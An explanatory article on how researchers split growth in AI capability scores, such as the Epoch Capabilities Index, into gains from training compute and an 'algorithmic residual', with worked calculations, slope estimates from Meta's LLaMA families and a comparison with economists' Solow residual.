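# Splitting AI capability growth into training compute and an algorithmic residual

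## Capability indices, training compute and effective compute

AI models improve from year to year because developers train them with more computation and get more capability out of each unit of computation through better model designs, training methods and data. To separate the two, researchers usually measure one year's rise in the best models' scores, estimate how much of it came from larger training runs, and credit the remainder, called the algorithmic residual, to "algorithmic progress".

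This split matters for forecasts. If larger training runs account for most of the rise in capability, progress should slow once companies can no longer afford to enlarge them. If the residual is large, a capability that takes a very large training run today may be within reach of much smaller developers a few years later. Economists also use the residual's growth rate to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

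### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers cut the training text. (If the model goes through the same text more than once, every pass counts.)

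Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a documentation page from a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" requires about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also includes a "backward pass", which works out how to adjust each parameter and uses about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6.

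Trinity Large, an open model from Arcee AI, is an example. It has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 13 billion of them on any one token. Only these active parameters count towards training compute, because the others are not used in the arithmetic for that token. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), pre-training used 17 trillion tokens. The rule then gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high.

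Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little training in following instructions.

Post-training is everything developers do to the base model after pretraining, such as supervised fine-tuning on example answers or using reinforcement learning to reward good responses. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model whose post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

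The training-compute figure for Trinity Large covers only pre-training, and Epoch AI's database likewise lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A training-compute figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which stages it includes, and two sources can correctly report different totals for the same model.

### How a capability index is fitted

The other quantity to measure is capability, which researchers normally test with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark works badly over long periods because it only separates models within a limited range of ability. Models below that range all score near zero, and those above it score near 100%. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this ceiling, or "saturate", within one to three years.

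A capability index gets around the problem by merging many benchmarks into one score per model. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The index rests on one formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

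expected score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 100% as capability increases further. The benchmark slope, α_b, sets how steeply the score rises.

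Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model whose index score rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

These capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, so a computer estimates them together by searching for the values that bring the formula's expected scores closest to the real ones. This works because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover. Suppose models A and B have scores on an easy benchmark, and models B and C have scores on a hard one. Model B's two results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which allows a comparison of A with C even though no benchmark covers both. The 2025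 paper combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way. The current version of the ECI uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a central one, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, multiplied by a slope, so one could shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any prediction. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A score of 150 does not mean "15% more capable" than a score of 130, and a yearly gain in points cannot be converted into FLOP until someone works out how many points a given increase in compute produces.

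The index is fitted to benchmark scores alone, without release dates, developers' names or training compute. This is its most useful property for splitting progress into its sources. Ho and colleagues brought in dates and compute only after they had the capability scores. They found that the scores of the best models rose roughly linearly over time, and that scores across models rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. These findings count as evidence because neither relationship was built into the index.

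The fit assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues accept is false in detail. Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count double. An index therefore measures general capability only as its benchmarks represent it, and it probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

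### Effective compute

Capability indices are measured in points and training compute in FLOP, and effective compute connects the two. If a developer trains models of several sizes with a single recipe, meaning a fixed set of methods and data, their index scores should lie close to a rising straight line when plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of that line, called the index slope, is the number of points the recipe gains for each order of magnitude (factor of ten) increase in training compute.

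Now the developer improves the recipe, perhaps by filtering poor text out of the training data. Each capability level takes less compute than before, so the whole line moves to the left. If the new recipe needs a quarter of the compute to reach any given score, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does as well as the old recipe would have with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the run's effective compute. In general, effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a fixed reference recipe.

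Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, describes this picture in the essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) and gives a real example of the shift. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020), yet it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. On the graph, the two models have the same horizontal position but very different heights. The efficiency gain is how far right one would have to move along the older line to reach gpt-oss-20b's height with GPT-3's recipe.

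Effective compute is hypothetical, since in most cases nobody has trained the old recipe at the larger size. The picture also assumes that the new line runs parallel to the old one, so the gain is the same factor for small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important improvements break this assumption.

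### Why the algorithmic part is a remainder

A company can in principle count the training compute it used, because it knows how many chips ran and for how long. It has no such record of a recipe's efficiency, and nobody can work that out from the finished model. To measure it directly, a researcher would have to train models of several sizes with both the old recipe and the new one, then compare how the two scale. Researchers have done this with small models, but at the size of today's leading models each training run would be very expensive. Released models can't replace these runs because, as Ho remarks, they can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day.

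Researchers estimate how much of the rise in capability the growth in training compute should have produced, and credit the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to the way economists estimate productivity, which it closely resembles.

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow asked how much of a country's economic growth comes from having more machines and more workers, and how much from using them better. Solow wrote output as A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is a multiplier for how productively the economy uses both. Nobody can observe A. But if capital and labour each earn what they add to output, their shares of national income show how strongly output responds to each. The growth of A is then a matter of subtraction:

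growth of A = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

In economics, the Solow residual, or growth in total factor productivity, is the part of output growth that growth in inputs doesn't explain. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) gives official figures for American private business between 1948 and 1996. Output grew by 3.4% a year, while labour input grew by 1.4% and capital services by 3.7%. After weighting, the growth in inputs accounted for roughly two-thirds of the growth in output. The remaining 1.2 percentage points were counted as productivity growth.

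Those 1.2 points are not necessarily all technology. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance" in 1956. According to Hulten, it can include the technical and organisational innovation that economists want to measure, but also measurement error, omitted inputs and errors from assuming the wrong form of production function. Random errors might cancel out over many years, but systematic errors do not, and economists have argued for decades over how much of measured productivity growth they explain.

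The AI version has the same weakness. Suppose training compute grew fivefold in a year but the available estimates show a fourfold rise. The missing factor of 1.25 ends up in the residual, where it can't be distinguished from better algorithms. So does the effect of any input that isn't counted as training compute, such as spending on better data. For example, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experimental study of professionals doing consulting and analysis tasks with AI help, estimates the total effect of a year's model progress at 0.083 and the effect of compute at 0.048. It attributes the other 0.035 to algorithmic progress, a category that also includes users getting better at working with the models.

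The AI calculation is less reliable than Solow's in one respect. Economists can take the weight on each input from wages and profits, but no market price shows how many index points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Researchers have to estimate this index slope from the models themselves, and any error in it also becomes part of the residual.

### From single benchmarks to indices

The idea of effective compute is older than the capability indices. Hernandez and Brown used it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) to combine growth in training compute and growth in efficiency in a single graph. In image recognition, they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, had fallen by a factor of 44.

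*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the usual starting point for language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results on how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next token in three standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates prediction error to model size and amount of data, and added terms that let the same model size and amount of data count for more each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold each year.

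That threefold figure is still widely quoted, often without its error bars. The paper's interval for the halving time ran from about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, later found a bug in the code, but fixing it changed little. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, the paper attributes a gain of about 22,000 times to algorithms and about a million times to physical compute, so compute supplied slightly under two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The paper presents this extrapolation cautiously because its data contained no direct example of an efficiency gain nearly that large.

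The study covered only pre-training and measured how well models predict text. Neither choice suits recent models well, because developers now put much of their effort into post-training, and people judge models by whether they can solve problems or write working software. Benchmarks for those abilities exist, but most saturate too soon to show a trend over many years. An index that links these benchmarks gives a series long enough to compare with training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues made this comparison with their own index in 2025.

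## Carrying out the subtraction, with worked numbers

Ho and colleagues base the calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* on the equation of the straight line that relates a fixed recipe's scores to the logarithm of training compute:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's index score, F is its training compute, k is the index slope, and b is the height of the line, which rises when a developer finds a better recipe.

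### The subtraction formula

From one year to the next, the leading developers increase F and also improve b. If k stays constant, the index rises by the sum of the two effects:

growth of C = (k × growth of log F) + growth of b

Dividing both sides by k and moving the compute term across gives the subtraction:

(growth of b) / k = (growth of C) / k − growth of log F

The left-hand side is the algorithmic residual, the improvement in the recipe converted from index points into compute. On the right-hand side, (growth of C) / k is the growth in effective compute.

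These quantities are all logarithms, so the last step is to convert them back into a factor per year. Ho and colleagues use natural logarithms, in which one unit is a factor of e, or about 2.72. In base 10, one unit is an order of magnitude (OOM). Either base gives the same answer as long as k uses the same one. For example, a slope of 0.168 per natural unit equals 0.387 per OOM.

The growth of the index is the easiest term to measure, since it requires only scores and release dates. Estimating the growth of log F requires training-compute estimates for leading models over several years. The slope is the hardest to obtain because it requires scores and compute figures for several models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same recipe, and few developers publish enough detail.

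Errors in k also distort the estimate the most. Because k divides the growth of the index, halving it doubles the growth of effective compute in OOMs. This squares the yearly factor, so an estimate of 26 times a year would become about 700.

### The calculation in Ho and colleagues' paper

Ho and colleagues measure capability on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Between 2023 and late 2025 the capability frontier, meaning the models with the highest score at their release, rose by 0.55 units a year. Their slope is 0.168, and they find that b rose by 0.297 a year. The whole calculation is then:

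- Growth of effective compute: 0.55 / 0.168 = 3.27, a factor of about 26 a year.
- Algorithmic residual: 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, a factor of about 6 a year.
- Left for training compute: 3.27 − 1.77 = 1.50, a factor of about 4.5 a year.

The 4.5 should be read with caution because it comes from subtracting one trend from another, and the two trends cover different sets of models. The 0.55 covers all record-setting models, whether or not anyone has estimated their training compute, but the 0.297 covers only those that have a compute estimate and that the researchers did not class as distilled (trained on the outputs of another model). Although the paper did not measure the 4.5, the figure is reassuringly close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in its data on large training runs.

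The growth of effective compute is uncertain. The 95% interval for the rise in the index is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which at the same slope means effective compute grows by a factor of 15 to 54 a year. The estimate also depends on the starting date. When Ho and colleagues include the few models they have from before 2023, the rise drops to 0.42 units a year, or a factor of about 12 in effective compute.

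#### How they estimate the slope and the residual

In the first of two steps, Ho and colleagues look for families of models that share the same recipe (algorithms and data), plot each family's scores against the logarithm of training compute, and take the slope of the fitted line. They compare models within a family because, across the whole field, newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, which makes it hard to tell which of the two raised the score.

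Only three families had enough data: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and Llama 3.1, all open models from Meta. The 0.168 in the calculation above is the average of their slopes.

After settling k, the researchers calculate b for each model by subtracting k × log F from its score. They keep the non-distilled models on the capability frontier, fit a line to b against release date, and divide the line's slope by k. This gives the central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. Equivalently, if developers had stopped enlarging their training runs, the best scores would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year.

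The estimate depends heavily on which family the slope comes from. The table shows the estimate for each family, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Family that supplies k | k | Yearly growth of b | Residual on the capability frontier | Residual on the frontier in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

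A low slope raises the residual in two ways. It attributes less of the rise in scores to compute, so b must grow faster to explain the rest, and it converts each unit of b into more compute. This is how slopes of 0.20 and 0.12, which look fairly close, lead to residuals of 4 and 20 times a year.

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, which is much higher than earlier estimates, but they could not find out why that family's slope is so low. Distillation of the smaller models might have explained the low slope, but as far as they know, Meta did not distil them. They kept the family in the average because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

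Together, the three families give a range of 1 to 50 times a year. Epoch AI's summary for general readers includes only the central figure, "around six times". Even the full range may be too narrow, because each interval in the table accounts for b's scatter around its trend but treats k as known exactly.

#### Following the best recipe instead of the best model

For the last column of the table, Ho and colleagues also followed the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their size. They did this because the models on the capability frontier don't always have the best recipes, since a company can take the lead with an ordinary recipe and a very large training run. The central estimate rises to about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

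This is arguably closer to what people mean by algorithmic progress, since it follows the best available recipe, but it is more sensitive to errors in the data. If someone underestimates a model's training compute, its calculated b will be too high, and the model may be counted as a record when it isn't one. Picking the highest value at each date tends to select such errors. The capability frontier has less of this problem because training compute doesn't affect which models are on it.

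#### Fitting one line through all the models

Three families provide little data for estimating a slope. As an alternative, Ho and colleagues fitted a single line to every model with a compute estimate, which gives k = 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). With this k, the residual falls to 2.7 times a year on the capability frontier (1.1 to 6.5) and 3.5 times a year on the frontier in b (2.6 to 4.8).

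The pooled slope is probably too high, as the researchers point out. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the true slope is 0.168, b rises by 0.3 a year, and training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 1.61 in natural logarithms. A frontier model released one year later will then score 0.168 × 1.61 + 0.3 = 0.57 units higher. Someone who plots only these frontier models against compute will find a slope of 0.57 / 1.61 = 0.35, more than twice the true value. Because the line passes through every point, they will attribute the entire rise to compute and find no residual.

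The real sample is less extreme because it also includes small models released alongside large ones. These differ in compute but not much in date, which pulls the slope back towards its true value. Some of the bias remains, and a larger sample does not remove it. The pooled estimate draws on many models, so its interval is narrow, but that interval does not account for the bias.

One remedy is to include the release date in the regression to account for recipes improving over time. Ho and colleagues also tried this and got a residual of about 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. In this version b rises by 0.37 units a year, which implies a slope of only about 0.12. But date and compute rise together so closely that the data provide little information for separating their effects. The same models can therefore give a residual of 3 or 20 times a year, depending on whether the regression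 includes the date.

#### Checks that don't need a slope

The researchers also tried to estimate the residual directly from the data. They grouped models into capability bands 0.3 units wide and looked for later models that reached the same band with less training compute. This measures catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. The estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold reduction per year, with a median of about 10-fold.

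They held compute constant instead. Starting from a model on the capability frontier, they looked at later models with roughly the same training compute (within a factor of √2) and measured how fast the best scores rose. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. At a slope of 0.168, a rise of 0.4 units is equivalent to using about 11 times as much compute, so the two medians are fairly close, and both are somewhat above the central estimate of 6.

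Ho and colleagues treat these results only as rough checks because each one rests on very few models. Comparing two models directly can be very misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were a monthly rate of progress, it would compound to a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, in a year.

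### Repeating the calculation on the ECI

The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same kind of scale with different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The rise of 0.55 units a year in Ho and colleagues' paper therefore corresponds to about 13 ECI points a year, and their slope corresponds to about 9 points per OOM.

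More recent data give a similar rate of growth. Epoch AI fitted a line to 13 models that set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. All 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among earlier non-reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of headline figures updated in November, still gives 14 points. A few days after that update, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line predicted about 168. If later models also score above the line, 14 will turn out to be too low, but one model is not enough to change the estimate.

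*Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, or 0.70 OOMs a year. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval for that factor at 4 to 6.

The remaining quantity is the slope, which can be estimated from a family of models with known compute. Meta disclosed enough about two of its families to do this. One is the original LLaMA family, which *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the smallest model on 1 trillion tokens and the largest on 1.4 trillion, so the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 4 × 10²² and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for pre-training. These two models scored 96 and 110 in the September 2026 version of the ECI. A line through all four sizes rises by about 12 points per OOM of compute.

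Llama 3.1 followed in 2024, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training compute ranges from about 7 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the September scores range from 115 to 129. The fitted slope is about 8 points per order of magnitude of compute.

With the LLaMA slope, effective compute grows by 14 / 12 = 1.17 OOMs a year. Subtracting 0.70 OOMs for training compute leaves a residual of 0.47 OOMs, or a factor of about 3 a year. With the Llama 3.1 slope, effective compute grows by 14 / 8 = 1.75 OOMs a year, and the residual is 1.05 OOMs, or a factor of about 11 a year.

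Neither figure still held by the end of the autumn. Epoch AI has since replaced its method of fitting the index with a Bayesian one. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores moved by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The scores of older and weaker models moved much further. The four LLaMA models now score 78, 86, 97 and 102, according to Epoch AI's entries *LLaMA-7B*, *LLaMA-13B*, *LLaMA-33B* and *Llama 2-70B*, the last of which lists the largest LLaMA for comparison. The three Llama 3.1 models now score 111, 125 and 128, according to *Llama 3.1-8B*, *Llama 3.3 70B* and *Llama 3.1-405B*.

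These changes make both slopes steeper. The table repeats the calculation with the new scores, but keeps the index growth at 14 points a year because the leading models' scores hardly changed.

| Family and version of the ECI | Slope (points per OOM) | Effective compute (OOMs a year) | Minus training compute | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, September 2026 | 12 | 1.17 | 0.47 | 3× |
| Llama 3.1, September 2026 | 8 | 1.75 | 1.05 | 11× |
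| LLaMA, November 2026 | 21 | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.9× |
| Llama 3.1, November 2026 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 5× |

With the original LLaMA models as the reference, the residual fell from a threefold yearly gain to a slight yearly loss. This fall came from a change in the statistical method, since the models and compute figures stayed the same between September and November.

Epoch AI warns users that scores "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed", but LLaMA-7B's score fell by 18 points. The new score is well outside the model's 90% interval from September, which ran from about 86 to 103.

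A possible reason is that the method in Ho and colleagues' paper penalized large parameter values, which tends to pull extreme scores towards the middle. Epoch AI explains that the new method instead gives capability a flat prior, which treats all values within a very wide range as equally likely beforehand. The scores of very weak models could then spread further apart. Weak models are also far from the two models that fix the scale, and most of their results come from old benchmarks that can't distinguish between today's leading models.

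This makes the original LLaMA family a poor reference for the current frontier. Applying its slope to models that score between 137 and 174 assumes that a point corresponds to the same amount of compute at both ends of the scale. Llama 3.1 is the better choice because its compute and scores are closer to those of current models, and its slope changed less in the refit.

The figure of 8 points per OOM, however, is an average over a curve that flattens. On the September scores, the family gained about 10 points between the 8-billion and 70-billion models, for 0.94 OOMs of compute, but only 3.5 points between the 70-billion and 405-billion models, for 0.78 OOMs. The slope fell from about 11 points per OOM to less than 5. A model larger than Llama 3.1-405B might well gain less than 8 points per OOM, in which case the true residual would be higher.

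The uncertainty about training compute is modest by comparison. Assuming that compute grows 6 times a year instead of 4 changes the residual by 0.18 OOMs, or a factor of 1.5. On the November scores, switching from one Llama family to the other changes it by 0.73 OOMs, or a factor of more than 5.

### Subtracting trends and subtracting model by model

The ECI calculation takes the growth of the index and the growth of training compute from separate sources, then subtracts one trend from the other. For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues instead calculate b for each model from its score and training compute, then fit a trend to those values.

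The two methods give different answers only if they use different models, because the trend in b is the trend in C minus k times the trend in log F.

The difference is small for Ho and colleagues. Dividing their 26-fold annual growth in effective compute by Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth in training compute gives a residual of 5.3. The interval of 4 to 6 times for compute gives a residual between 4.4 and 6.6, a range that includes the model-by-model estimate of about 6.

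Elsewhere the mismatch could be serious. Epoch AI's trend of 5 times a year follows the models that were among the five largest by training compute at the time, while the growth of the index follows the models with the highest scores. A company can take the lead in capability without one of the largest training runs, and a very large run can produce a model that isn't the best.

Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year. With the September slope for LLaMA, effective compute grew by 0.5 OOMs a year, less than the 0.70 OOMs attributed to training compute. The residual is then about 0.6 times a year, which would mean that developers' recipes were getting worse. The Llama 3.1 slope gives 1.1 times, or almost no progress.

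Neither result is believable for a period in which small open models improved so visibly. On the September ECI, for example, Llama 3.1-8B scored higher than the largest LLaMA of early 2023, which has eight times as many parameters. (The newer model did have slightly more training compute, because Meta trained it on far more text.)

One likely explanation is that the training compute of the models leading the index in 2023 and 2024 was not growing fivefold each year. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The capability frontier did not move during that year, but the formula still subtracted 0.70 OOMs for growth in training compute. Slopes that are too steep for models of that size would have a similar effect, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from this calculation.

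Working model by model avoids this problem, since every score is paired with the compute that produced it, but it excludes any model without a compute estimate. All 13 of the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's trend come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and these companies don't publish the training compute of their leading models. The remaining sample may be very small and unrepresentative. If the missing models have unusually good training recipes, for instance, leaving them out will make the residual too low.

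Using outside estimates for missing compute figures allows more models to be included but can make the reasoning circular. When a developer has disclosed nothing useful, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the model's benchmark results. A high score then leads to a high compute estimate, so the subtraction may attribute a gain from better training methods to additional compute.

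## Choosing which growth rate of training compute to subtract

By Ho and colleagues' figures, effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. The residual is 26 divided by the yearly growth factor of training compute, so halving that factor doubles the residual. Published growth factors for the largest models mostly fall between 3.5 and 5 a year. They count only a model's final training run, not the experiments that led up to it, but they cover different groups of models in different years. Among the models that set capability records, training compute may have grown much more slowly than any of these rates.

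### Published growth rates

The most common choice is Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute for the five largest models at each date. The rate was still fivefold a year in the November 2026 update, which amounts to a roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute since 2020.

Most of the data behind this rate is older than the update. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the data on closed models after early 2025 as limited. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI listed was still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grew 5 times a year, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI lists no run of that size, but the leading companies could have done one without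 disclosing it.

An older analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to May 2024, shows how much the growth rate depends on the choice of models and years. The table gives its main results, with 90% intervals.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
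| Notable language models | 2017 to 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |
| OpenAI's largest models | 2017 to 2024 | 5.3× (2.5–10.2) |

A notable model is one that is highly cited, set a benchmark record, matters historically or is widely used. Epoch AI first measured this group's long-run growth rate at 4.4, for 2010 to 2022, and later at 4.1, after collecting about three times as many compute estimates.

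The growth rate of 9.5 times a year for language models mostly reflects catching up. Language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds and drew level around 2020, after which their growth slowed to about 5 times a year. The size of the leading group makes little difference to the rate since 2010, which stays between 5.15 and 5.44 for any group from the 5 largest models to the 20 largest.

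Individual outliers can change the estimated growth rate more. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, used exceptional amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 because they raise the starting point.

In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gets a lower rate, 3.5 times a year, by multiplying the growth in training spending (about 2.6 times a year) by the growth in compute per dollar (about 1.35 times a year). This was Greenblatt's best guess for the years after 2025, assuming that companies would stop making their training runs longer. Run length had previously grown about 1.4 times a year. Including that growth raises the rate to 4.9, which nearly matches Epoch AI's figure for past years.

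The spending figures have also changed. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year. Multiplying these gives compute growth of 5.2 times a year. That figure includes the effect of longer runs, since longer runs cost more. The match with 5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers often calculate the cost of a run from its compute. An error in the compute estimates would then appear in both figures.

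### Matching the compute rate to the index

The compute growth rate should cover the same years as the capability growth it is subtracted from. Ho and colleagues' 26-fold growth covers 2023 to late 2025, and the ECI's rise of 14 points a year covers September 2024 to June 2026. A compute trend that starts in 2020 includes the roughly 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came before both periods.

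Shortening the window fixes this, but leaves few models to fit. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Dividing 26 by the two ends of that interval gives residuals of about 17 and 2.

Some series follow only the largest model at each date. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* does this with Epoch AI's data. This "running maximum" stays flat between records and then jumps. An overestimate of one record-holder's compute stays in the series until a larger model comes out. A line through the five largest models at each date depends less on any one estimate. It can also rise without a new record, as other companies catch up with the leader.

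Both growth rates should also use the same kind of date. The index dates a model by its release, which may be many months after training. This delay affects the measured growth rate only if it changes over time. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year by training date, and over two years the delay shrinks from eight months to four. The models released in those two years span 28 months of training dates, so compute appears to grow about 6.5-fold a year when measured by release date.

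Another mismatch arises when a company builds several models on one pre-training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The ECI scores them separately, and as of September 2026 R1's score is almost 7 points higher, although it came out less than a month after V3. The index can therefore rise several times while the count of separate large runs stays the same.

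Following one company avoids mixing developers with different strategies, but leaves even fewer models to estimate from. Training compute for OpenAI's largest models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year, while the estimate from its five flagship GPT models is 10.9, with an interval from 4 to 63. A series for OpenAI would still be informative, because the company made 10 of the 13 models that set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026.

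*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability using data from METR, an evaluation group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. To estimate algorithmic progress, it takes the growth of training compute from the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have compute estimates, rather than from a general trend. The compute and capability figures therefore describe largely the same models, though those without a compute estimate are missing from the compute figures.

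### The largest models and the most capable models

The compute frontier consists of the models with the largest training runs at their release, which are often not the models on the capability frontier. If a company trains a very large model that doesn't take the lead in capability, the run raises the growth rate of the compute frontier but not that of the index. Subtracting the compute frontier's growth rate then attributes to compute gains it didn't produce, so the residual comes out too low.

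This happened repeatedly in 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 had the largest pre-training runs that Greenblatt knew of in May 2025, and Grok 4 then had the largest known training run overall. None of the three set an ECI record. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 reached 138 and 139, below the 143 of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, although GPT-4.5 did lead among models without reasoning training. Grok 4 scored 146.9, just below o3-pro's 147.5. That gap is well within the error of the scores, but even a narrow lead for Grok 4 would have added almost nothing to the trend.

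Over a longer period, the mismatch may be in the opposite direction. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute of notable models as its compute frontier, and notes that compute would rise more steeply if only the top-performing models were included. For those models, subtracting 4.1-fold growth would make the residual too high.

#### Evidence of a slowdown

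Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that compute grew slowly at the capability frontier. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Tripling over that period is growth of about 1.55 times a year, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have raised compute 56-fold.

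Redwood Research similarly wrote in May 2025 that Grok 3 was roughly on the long-run compute trend, but that other companies did not seem to have released and kept in use a model trained with much more compute than GPT-4. Both accounts depend on outside estimates for closed models, but those estimates would have to be far too low for a 56-fold increase to have occurred.

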